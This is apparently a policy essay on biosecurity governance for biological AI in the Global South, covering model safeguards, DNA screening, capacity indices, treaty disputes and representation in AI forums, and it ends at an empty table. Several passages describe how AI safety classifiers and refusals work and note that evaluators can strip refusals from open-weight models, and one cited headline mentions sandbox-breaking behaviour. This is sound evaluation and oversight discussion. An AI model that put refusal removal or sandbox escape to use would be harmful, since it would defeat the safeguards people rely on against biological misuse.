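# Biosecurity governance in the Global South: capacity gaps and the case for regional frameworks

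## Biological AI, biosecurity and where oversight can act

Biosecurity governance consists of the laws, institutions and routine checks that governments use to try to prevent harm from dangerous biological material and knowledge. For decades it dealt mostly with the storage and transport of pathogens and toxins, and with who had access to laboratories. It now also has to deal with AI models, which can help a user design proteins and small viral genomes and plan the experiments to test them. Most of the rules written in response come from a few wealthy states and the companies that build the models. The Global South, a loose name for the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, has had little part in writing them, though an outbreak elsewhere can spread to these countries and many of them would struggle to contain it.

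### The basic terms

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to dangerous biological material, or its accidental release. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of such material, and the theft or misuse of the knowledge and tools for making it. A single agency often handles both, and some measures, such as a locked, well-ventilated room, serve both purposes.

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A study of what makes a virus more transmissible can help a health ministry decide which strains to watch, but it could also help someone make a virus spread more easily. Regulators have often policed such work with lists of named pathogens. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that lists suit AI badly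 because a model may help produce something that isn't on any list. They want evaluators to ask what a model enables its user to do, starting with anything that could contribute to a pandemic. They concede that lists still work for controlling access to whole organisms.

Biological AI is any AI system that substantially helps with biological work. General language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, are trained mainly on text. Users can ask them questions in ordinary language and get an explanation of a method, possible reasons an experiment failed, or analysis code. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, usually DNA or protein sequences, and return a predicted structure or a new sequence. A novice can use a language model, but getting useful results from a design tool has usually required some training in biology.

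The difference matters for oversight because different groups control the two kinds of model. A handful of companies run the leading language models on their own servers, where they can refuse a request or close an account. Design tools are smaller, and many come from university groups that release them for free. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 leading tools closely. Of these, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it where the developer cannot supervise its use or refuse requests. The boundary between language models and design tools is also blurring. Pannu and colleagues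 point to early signs that language models can operate design tools for people who could not use them unaided.

### Five points of control

An AI-designed genetic sequence must go through several steps before it becomes a threat, and someone can intervene at each one. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* (2026), an article by engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing and health security, traces these steps from the model to the outbreak, which gives five points at which a government can act.

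| Point | What a regulator does there |
|---|---|
| AI model | Has the developer test a model for dangerous biological abilities before release, and limit what it will do and for whom. |
| Research proposal | Has a funder or an institutional biosafety committee (the body within a university or institute that reviews proposed biological work for risk) examine a project before it starts, with power to change or stop it. |
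| DNA order | Requires companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA to check both the sequence and the customer before they fill an order, a practice called synthesis screening. |
| Laboratory | Licenses and inspects facilities, and sets rules for containment, storage, transport and staff access. |
| Outbreak detection | Runs surveillance that can spot unusual disease early, and investigates whether the cause was natural, accidental or deliberate. |

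Anthropic's current practice is a fair example of control at the model. The company sells one underlying model in two versions. The public version, Fable, has classifiers that block most biology research tasks and pass the request to a weaker model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The other version, Mythos, has looser safeguards, and organisations in biomedical research can apply for it through a verification programme (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic also monitors how customers use its models. In September 2026, it blocked scientists whose use could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

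All of these are decisions by a private company, which can revise them at will. In early testing, biology blocks fell by about 40% when Anthropic moved from version 5.1 to 5.2 of Fable, which helps legitimate researchers, but no regulator in Nairobi or Dhaka took part in that decision. Some rich governments are paying for a say in such decisions. *Silicon meets DNA* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Few governments elsewhere could match that. A state with no AI developers or DNA manufacturers can still review proposals, inspect laboratories and look for outbreaks, and nobody abroad will do this work for it.

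Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as the step at which a digital design becomes a physical molecule, whichever model produced the design. That makes DNA orders a natural place for a check, even for designs from open-weight tools. But many screening systems look for resemblance to known hazards, and AI can produce working sequences that resemble them less.

### What biological AI adds to the risk

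The best-known result of 2026 concerns bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes the first reported generative design of a complete genome. The team used two design tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to generate thousands of candidate phage genomes, with a small, well-studied natural phage called ΦX174 as the template, and chose nearly 300 to build. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), 285 were successfully assembled and 16 of those produced working phages, a success rate of a little under 6%. The work is of medical interest because a mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives failed.

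Commentators disagree about how much danger this implies for people. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* (2026), thinks the risk is lower than with ordinary language models, because the yield is poor and somebody has to test each genome in a laboratory. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote goes further in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) and doubts that the phages should be called novel, comparing the system to a chatbot trained on many copies of one famous poem and then praised for writing poetry. That seems a bit too dismissive, because one of the phages used a protein from a distant relative and the mixture of phages did something that related natural phages could not. But the sceptics are right that the technology still has a long way to go. A genome has to replicate, package itself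 and suit its host, and *From prompts to genomes* (2026) argues that a model can write a plausible-looking sequence that does none of this. Chan and colleagues found no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and then showed that it worked.

Part of the reason may be that Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The model performs poorly on proteins from human viruses. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (2026) reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, in a commentary on the phage study, praise this safeguard but warn that further training on pathogen data could partly undo it. They say how easy that would be is an open question. Chan and colleagues describe one team that has tried such training, with modest success, and conclude that leaving data out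 is not enough by itself.

A different worry is that language models might let a beginner do what used to take years of training. The best public test so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus from a known sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading language models of mid-2025, with the biology safety classifiers switched off. The primary endpoint was finishing the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people with the models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

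The null result calls for caution, though, because so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. People with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range (0.74 to 2.62) that includes no improvement. The models are also old by the standards of the field.

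Results from computer-based tasks are much more worrying. In a 2026 study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, summarised in a review by Chan and colleagues, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. Other researchers cited in the review argue that the practical skill barrier is weaker than trials like Hong's imply. AI probably already helps a good deal with planning and analysis, and less with hands-on laboratory work.

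Developers make their own judgements, and Anthropic's are the most explicit. Under its thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, a view the company holds "with some uncertainty". In November, Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2. In the expert exercise behind that verdict, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of its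 own ideas. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it.

Anthropic's CB-1 finding and Hong's null result can both be right, because they concern models about a year apart and a company has reason to be cautious when it sets its own safeguards. A government that wanted to check would need its own biologists and evaluators, and access to the models with their safeguards off.

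### The international instruments

Five instruments form the background to national law. None of the four binding ones mentions AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or keeping biological agents for hostile purposes, "whatever their origin or method of production", which is broad enough to cover an agent designed by an AI model. The convention has no inspectorate, a gap its members have argued over for decades. Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and to control the materials used to make them. The International Health Regulations require nearly every state to maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, and to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing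 an event that might become an international emergency.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in force since 2003, governs the movement of living modified organisms across borders, and much of its work in practice concerns genetically modified crops. This causes confusion because many countries passed a "biosafety law" to carry out the protocol, so a state can have a biosafety act and a biosafety authority but no rules for laboratories that store dangerous pathogens. The fifth instrument, WHO's 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, is voluntary guidance for governments, research institutions, funders and publishers on managing accidents, misuse and dual-use research.

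Of the 54 African states in the Africa Health Security Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026), 49 have ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. But treaty duties apply to laboratories only once a parliament or ministry has turned them into national law, a step lawyers call domestication.

### Measuring capacity

Most statements about countries' biosecurity capacity come from a few scoring exercises. The Global Health Security Index, launched in 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and repeated in 2021, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The Africa Health Security Index adapts it for 54 African countries. African experts helped to choose the questions, and the Gates Foundation paid for the work, according to Africa Health Security Index's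 *About the AHS Index* (2026). The index groups 190 questions into 38 indicators and six categories, and uses a weighted sum to score each country from 0 to 100. Researchers at Economist Enterprise collected the data between June 2025 and January 2026, and teams at universities in Tunisia and South Africa checked them.

WHO's Joint External Evaluations, by contrast, start with a government assessing itself. A team of outside experts then talks to officials, visits sites and agrees scores from 1 to 5 across 19 technical areas. The experts can see things that ministries haven't published online. But governments choose whether and when to invite them, so the results come at irregular intervals and are hard to compare.

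Both indices use only public documents, which treats every country alike and rewards openness, but a practice nobody has written down can score zero. The African index's indicator for dual-use research, on which the continental average is just under 2 out of 100, covers whether a country has assessed what risky research it hosts, whether a law requires oversight, whether an agency is responsible for it, and whether a law requires the screening of synthetic DNA. A law that no one enforces would add a good deal to the score, while a university committee that turns down dangerous proposals every year without a national law behind it would add nothing. A low score is therefore decent evidence that formal national rules are missing, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside a particular institute.

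Capacity is also different from performance. The United States came first in the 2019 index and then recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. The Africa Health Security Index states that most countries with higher scores had lower pandemic mortality, but that political will and public trust, which no index can predict, shaped the outcome. A more immediate problem is that its own figures may not fully reflect the recent cuts in American and European aid, which paid for some of the capacity it counted.

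### An uneven category

States in the Global South differ widely in biological capacity. China trains leading AI models, makes synthetic DNA, runs laboratories at the highest containment level and has had a national biosecurity law since 2021, yet it negotiates alongside the developing countries at the United Nations. India has low average incomes and one of the world's largest vaccine industries. Brazil has long-established public research institutes and its own vaccine industry. Singapore would be excluded by an income test, but it belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, and any account of cooperation in Southeast Asia has to include it. A small state with one reference laboratory and no dual-use rules has to decide where to start, whereas China, India, Brazil and Singapore often have to decide how to use the capacity they have and whether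 to share it with their neighbours.

Continental averages can hide large regional differences. In the African index, Southern Africa scores 52.7 on detection and reporting, while Central Africa scores 26.7. Asia and Latin America have no equivalent index, and the last worldwide edition dates from 2021, before most of the AI systems described above existed. The African figures are the best recent data on any part of the Global South, but they are evidence only about Africa.

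## Why the rules have been written in wealthy states

Companies in wealthy states build the leading biological AI models, and this is the usual explanation for why those states write the rules on biological AI. It does not explain why the United States and its allies had already written many of the rules on dangerous pathogens and DNA orders before these models existed. Other explanations include American security policy, the membership of international forums, the location of funders and experts, and the priorities of Southern governments. Some of these explanations are much stronger than others, and none is sufficient alone.

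### Where companies build the models

The most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer and so have to govern models built elsewhere. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) explains why the gap is hard to close. Training a leading model could cost $1 billion by 2027, and almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. In Africa, only 37% of people use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Universities in poorer countries often lack the computers and specialist staff to train researchers, and the researchers they do train can earn more abroad.

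But a government can regulate frontier developers without having any of its own. The European Union has none by Schwab and colleagues' measure, since France's Mistral falls below their threshold for computing power. The EU still passed the AI Act in 2024, and they found no other jurisdiction among the twenty that imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Unlike Malawi, the EU has a huge, rich market that companies don't want to leave and thousands of officials whose job is to write regulations.

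The location of frontier companies doesn't explain much about where the rules for biological design tools are written. These tools are cheaper to build than frontier models and come from dozens of countries, so many governments without a frontier company have developers of their own to regulate.

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, doubts that states outside the AI frontier should try to regulate model developers. He argues that even the EU's law has faltered through repeated delays, and that the United States won't let international agreements bind its AI industry. He thinks these states should instead govern how people use AI within their borders. If he is right, a small country can reasonably leave model rules to others and assign its few officials to other work.

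### A security policy with American origins

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. After the attacks, Congress tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous pathogens, and spending on biodefence rose steeply. An American advisory board set up in the following years wrote the standard definition of "dual-use research of concern", and in 2010 the US health department issued guidance for companies on screening DNA orders.

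Much of the vocabulary for discussing biological AI therefore comes from one country's response to one attack. The security framing is still strong in Washington. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, published in September 2026, cites a report that the White House had told senior officials at several agencies to look at how to counter biological threats that advanced AI makes possible.

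The anthrax letters help explain the scale of the American effort, but it began before them. Congress had ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens in 1996, after a man with links to white supremacists obtained plague bacteria by mail order. There was concern outside the United States too. South Africa, whose apartheid government had run a secret chemical and biological weapons programme called Project Coast, passed a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 1993.

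The rules' American origins matter more for their form than for their aims. American law relies on FBI checks of laboratory staff and federal inspections of registered facilities. A country with one reference laboratory and no inspectors can't simply copy that system, even if its government agrees with all of the system's aims.

### Export controls and the promise in Article X

Some governments have an older reason to distrust the word "biosecurity", which is that two articles of the Biological Weapons Convention can conflict. Article III bars members from passing biological weapons, or the means of making them, to anyone. Article X gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and requires them to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development when they carry out the treaty. A fermenter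 that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so a government reviewing an application to export one has to weigh both articles.

Wealthy exporters set up their own export controls outside the treaty. They formed the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had obtained materials for its chemical weapons through ordinary trade, and added biological items in the early 1990s. The group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. Members agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, and each requires its exporters to get a licence for anything listed. If one member has refused a sale, others are expected to consult it before approving that sale. India, Mexico and Argentina belong to the group, but China, Brazil and every African and Southeast Asian state do not.

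Iran has been the most persistent critic, and many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, share the complaint. A state can join the convention, keep its promises and still fail to get equipment because a group of states it doesn't belong to has decided that the sale is risky. It has nowhere to appeal, so critics have asked for a procedure under the convention to review such refusals.

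Defenders reply that Article III obliges exporters to do something, and that a licence requirement isn't a ban. I think they have the stronger legal case, because exporters can't honour a right to trade for peaceful purposes without some way of finding out the purpose. But the critics are on firmer ground about procedure, since a state harmed by a refusal has no say in the lists or the decision.

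This dispute has already damaged the treaty once. Between 1995 and 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections, and several developing countries wanted limits on export controls in return. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, some weeks before the anthrax letters, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. India spent years criticising export-control groups, then joined one, the Australia Group, in 2018. By then it had a large biotechnology industry and an interest in being treated as a trusted supplier.

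A proposal to restrict access to a biological model, or to vet people who order DNA, can remind officials of the fermenter argument. They may be wrong about the motive, but their practical worry is fair, because a vetting scheme designed around well-known Western universities could easily turn away a legitimate scientist in Harare.

In 2022, the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its agenda puts verification alongside cooperation under Article X, so that each side has something to gain. In December 2024, members came close to creating one body to organise cooperation and assistance and another to review developments in science, but they failed to reach consensus, which any single government can block. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

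The argument about what to build was still going on in late 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the convention as facing "a defining test". According to Lopez Conte's *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had been holding dialogues on scientific advice and practical tools for the treaty. On 25 November, Khotcholava argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures should cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel. This activity suggests that the main questions remain open, but it gives little indication of how close the delegations are to a deal. A scientific body would be especially useful for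 AI, because the convention has no standing group of experts who could tell all its members what a new model can do.

### Seats in the AI forums

Southern governments have had some part in the main AI agreements, but it varies a great deal from one to the next.

| Agreement or body | Who wrote it or belongs to it | Southern participants |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | The G7 governments and the EU | None among the G7 |
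| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and others |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The EU's institutions | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Council of Europe members, the EU and eleven other states | Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay |
| International network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU | Kenya and Singapore |

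No state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was finished.

The network of safety institutes is the most relevant of these bodies to biological AI because its members compare methods for testing advanced models. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government coordinates it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts eleven members and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten, but in both cases only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South. Kenya is the only low- or middle-income member, and it was the only African country at the network's first meeting in November 2024, according to KBC's *Kenya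 Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

The network does not include India, one of the South's main scientific powers, although India has set up an AI safety institute. Its absence is odd because AISI said the network would meet at the summit India hosted in February 2026.

Okolo and Raji see a wider pattern of European and OECD principles spreading worldwide without the involvement of most of the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They worry that governments will import rules that don't fit their institutions. Their chapter is about AI in general, though, and taking part in an AI forum doesn't automatically lead to a biosecurity policy. The Council of Europe convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so having more African negotiators would probably not have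 added a clause on pathogens. Three African governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which does name biotechnology as an area of particular concern but is not binding.

Exclusion from the safety network probably does more harm, because its members learn early how to test models and get to know the people who test them. Many Southern governments would prefer to work through the United Nations, where every state has a seat. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports that the foreign ministers of BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance under the UN with meaningful participation by developing countries. The General Assembly had agreed that August to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can compel a company to open a model for testing.

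### Who pays and who advises

Expert groups often draft the ideas that governments later adopt. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), from INHR, a non-profit based in Geneva and the United States, illustrates who sits in these groups. The recommendations grew out of a dialogue, mainly about military AI, among experts from 13 countries, of which only China and India are in the Global South. Fourteen organisations endorsed the text, including four with a base in China and one in India. Only one had a base in Africa, in Guinea, and none came from Latin America. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate part of their wealth, funded the dialogue.

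Chinese institutions were well represented among the endorsers, so "Northern" is too crude a label. The gap is between a few scientific powers and everyone else, and it also affects the content of the recommendations. INHR recommends that governments build the capacity to test advanced models for dangerous biological abilities, using biologists, AI specialists and people from industry. That makes sense in London or Beijing, but a health ministry with two biosafety officers would need to know which of the 20 recommendations to do first, and the document doesn't rank them for such a reader.

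Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the Global South lacks evaluators more because of money than ability. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems across the Global South in a decade, while a British government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom alone. In their view, people acquire the skills once somebody requires an evaluation and pays for it, and development funders could do both now. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their cases also come from hospitals, welfare offices and job centres, where audits don't require expertise in virology. Still, few young biologists in Kampala will learn to test AI models if nobody there will hire them to do it.

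### Different priorities

Many Southern governments have more urgent uses for the same staff and money. A ministry fighting cholera will find it hard to justify a unit for AI-designed viruses, which are still a hypothetical threat to people. Schwab and colleagues observe that much AI policy in the countries they studied aims at a fair share of the benefits, such as computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. They write that this is the more pressing concern for many of these governments.

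The official texts support this. Okolo and Raji's summary of the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists risks including environmental damage, biased systems, job losses and threats to African values, but not biological misuse. In their 2025 declaration on AI, BRICS leaders asserted the right of all countries to "benefit from, develop, and use AI".

Access to medicines has been the central demand in health diplomacy for years. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO because a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might never be able to afford. Governments are still negotiating over the same problem. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) describes September's talks on a system, attached to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, that would link sharing pathogens to sharing benefits such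 as vaccines.

Southern governments do care about deliberate misuse. Most African states have ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, and better surveillance helps against any outbreak, whatever its cause. But their priorities complicate the demand for more seats. Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise the new safety institutes for concentrating on risks from frontier models, such as biology and cyberattacks, and neglecting the systems that already score poor people for benefits and jobs. If more Southern governments joined and shared that view, the institutes might spend less time on biosecurity.

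### The case for control at the source

A serious argument supports keeping the emphasis on rules in wealthy states. A model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them, so a regulator who sees only one application may miss the problem. Few companies can train a frontier model. If their home governments make them test for biological risks and install safeguards, people everywhere benefit, including in countries with no AI law. Asking 130 governments to repeat the work would waste the time of scarce experts.

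Whether the protection extends to other countries depends on how companies respond to regulation. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a firm can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers much fuller documentation, because paperwork is cheap to vary. They also cite the opposing argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that the European standard becomes the global one because making a separate version for each market would be expensive. The second argument seems more convincing for biological safeguards in frontier models, at least while companies keep the models on their own servers.

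The argument is much weaker for open-weight models, which include many of the riskier design tools. A user in one country can download a tool made in a second and order DNA from a third. If a pathogen then escapes, staff at the nearest hospital have to recognise it. Rules made in California or Brussels can make each of these events less likely, but regulators there can't inspect a laboratory in Dhaka or train its staff.

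Control at the source is therefore a good reason to regulate frontier developers first, but it doesn't justify letting their home governments decide alone which risks are acceptable. People elsewhere would share the harm and may lose access to useful tools when a safeguard is too strict.

### What changed in 2026

Southern governments and experts took up the subject more openly in 2026. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, a one-hour session dealt largely with biosecurity. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026), a biosecurity specialist argues that design tools have moved part of the risk from the laboratory, where inspectors could find it, to the design stage. He proposes strengthening the biosafety officers and information-security offices that some Indian institutions already have, so that several modest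 checks back each other up, rather than having a single authority in Delhi handle everything.

Another panellist wanted developers to assess powerful tools before release and to give vetted researchers wider access than the public. The panellist also warned that "any governance structure that conflates open source with danger makes a huge mistake", because laboratories with little money depend on free tools. This is close to the old Article X complaint, but it includes a proposal for safeguards. These views came from one session at a very large summit and don't amount to government policy.

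Scientists have held separate talks through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which grew out of contacts between Chinese and Western researchers and met in London in April 2026. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants said that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. These meetings have brought China into the discussion but have done little for countries that lack a leading AI industry.

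The most prominent intervention came from South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September. In his *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, he told the other leaders to listen to AI developers' own warnings, including about "assistance in biological weapons development". He agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies should face external checks and government authority, as airlines and drug companies do. He proposed that BRICS create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, with mandatory reporting of serious incidents and stronger safeguards as models improve.

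Ramaphosa tied this oversight to investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. ABC Color's *Sudáfrica propone en los BRICS crear un mecanismo para evaluar la inteligencia* (2026) reports that he also called for joint research on vaccines and diagnostics to strengthen the South's "medical sovereignty", and ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach* records his support for the BRICS vaccine research centre. This combination is more attractive to Southern governments than a request for restrictions alone.

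Biological weapons were one of many dangers listed, however. Ramaphosa took the warning from the companies because his government has little means of testing their models itself. A BRICS mechanism could draw on Chinese and Indian expertise, but the bloc has no permanent secretariat to run one. South Africa also had no national AI policy when he spoke. iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI* reports that the government had withdrawn its draft in April after readers found made-up academic citations in its reference list.

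## Laws and strategies for biological AI models

South Africa could adopt a new AI policy and still be unable to tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. To assess this risk and respond to it, a government needs legal authority over whoever builds or supplies the model, access to the model, biologists who understand the threat, suitable tests, secure computers, and the power to act on the results. Few governments in the Global South have all of these. Their options also depend on whether a company keeps the model on its own servers or lets anyone download it.

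### What overseeing a model requires

Legal authority is easiest to establish at home. Kenya can regulate a Kenyan developer, or a Nairobi hospital that uses an American model. It can also write a law that covers foreign developers, as the EU did, but a company that objected could stop serving Kenya at little cost. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, most duties fall on organisations that use, buy or host AI systems, and only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. Open-weight models are harder to regulate this way because no company keeps a list of the people who run them.

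To test a leading language model properly, a regulator also needs a version with its safeguards off, which companies share only by agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute has such agreements, but most governments don't and have to rely on what the developer or the UK chooses to publish. Small states have the least control over open-weight models but can study them most freely, because any government can download a copy without permission, remove the refusals and test what the model can still do.

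That kind of study could also give some warning, or at least a rough idea, of what closed models can do. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. The estimate uses a general index of capability, so the gap in biology might be larger or smaller. But it suggests that an evaluator in Accra with no access to closed models could still test models that aren't far behind them.

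The evaluator would need colleagues who have worked with viruses, because a computer scientist can score a multiple-choice test but can't easily tell whether a fluent set of laboratory instructions would work. Africa has such biologists, including at respected virology institutes in Dakar, Entebbe and Johannesburg. In *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026) identify a shortage specifically of people who can judge both advanced molecular biology and AI systems. National authorities there often have few inspectors, most of them trained in containment and waste management rather than computing.

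A country can use existing tests. *BioTIER* lists several, including LAB-Bench for general research skills, the Virology Capabilities Test for laboratory problems, and ABC-Bench, published in June 2026, for AI agents that carry out biological tasks. Most such tests suit language models. A design tool doesn't answer questions, so an evaluator has to compare its predictions with laboratory results, which takes both data and expertise. Testing the two kinds of model separately can also miss what they do together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, addresses this problem, concentrating on agents that use tools to design or optimise biological parts and plan experiments.

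The best evidence comes from trials with people. Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to settle the question, and few health ministries could afford even one of that size.

Computing is a further obstacle. Accurate answers to an evaluator's questions can themselves be hazardous, so evaluations should run on isolated machines that outsiders can't access. Large open-weight models also need several expensive processors. Masisi and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of researchers in Africa have access to high-performance computing. A government can rent capacity from a foreign cloud company, but it would then store its most sensitive findings on that company's servers. Many design tools run on much smaller machines, so they are a more realistic place to start.

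Finally, somebody has to be able to act on a bad result. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked this power. If a company hosts the model, a government can publish its findings, stop public bodies from buying the product, or try to block access to it. None of this forces the company to change the model, though a well-documented finding could embarrass it into doing so. Even the developer has few options with an open-weight model because, as Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index*, nobody can recall a tool after its release. The useful decisions come before release, and only a government with authority over the developer or a funder of the work can insist on them.

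A state without a frontier AI company can test open models, regulate its own developers and users, and set conditions on what it buys. It can't inspect a closed model without the company's consent or withdraw an open one from circulation. Schwab and colleagues argue that states can fill many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. They are right about legal authority and institutions, but filling those gaps doesn't give these states access to closed models.

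### What African strategies and laws cover

Tina Wünn's December 2024 study is the widest count of national policies. According to the summary on NTI's *Risky Business* blog, 27% of 141 countries in the Global South, or about 38, had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies addressed biosecurity. The count covers only what governments wrote in their AI strategies, so it doesn't show whether those countries had laws against biological weapons or competent laboratory inspectors. A country without a strategy might still regulate AI in some other way.

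The 27% figure also predates the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where RAND and NTI held the workshop on AI and biology that Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) describe in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*. Several governments have published AI policies since, so the figure is almost certainly too low now. The finding about content has held up better. Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 came out after the count, and Masisi and colleagues found that its plans for flexible regulation cover software and digital businesses but not computational biology.

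Masisi and colleagues read AI strategies, data-protection laws and biosafety laws from selected African countries. They found the same omission in all three types, though for different reasons.

| Type of instrument | Examples | What it deals with | Why it misses AI-assisted biological design |
|---|---|---|---|
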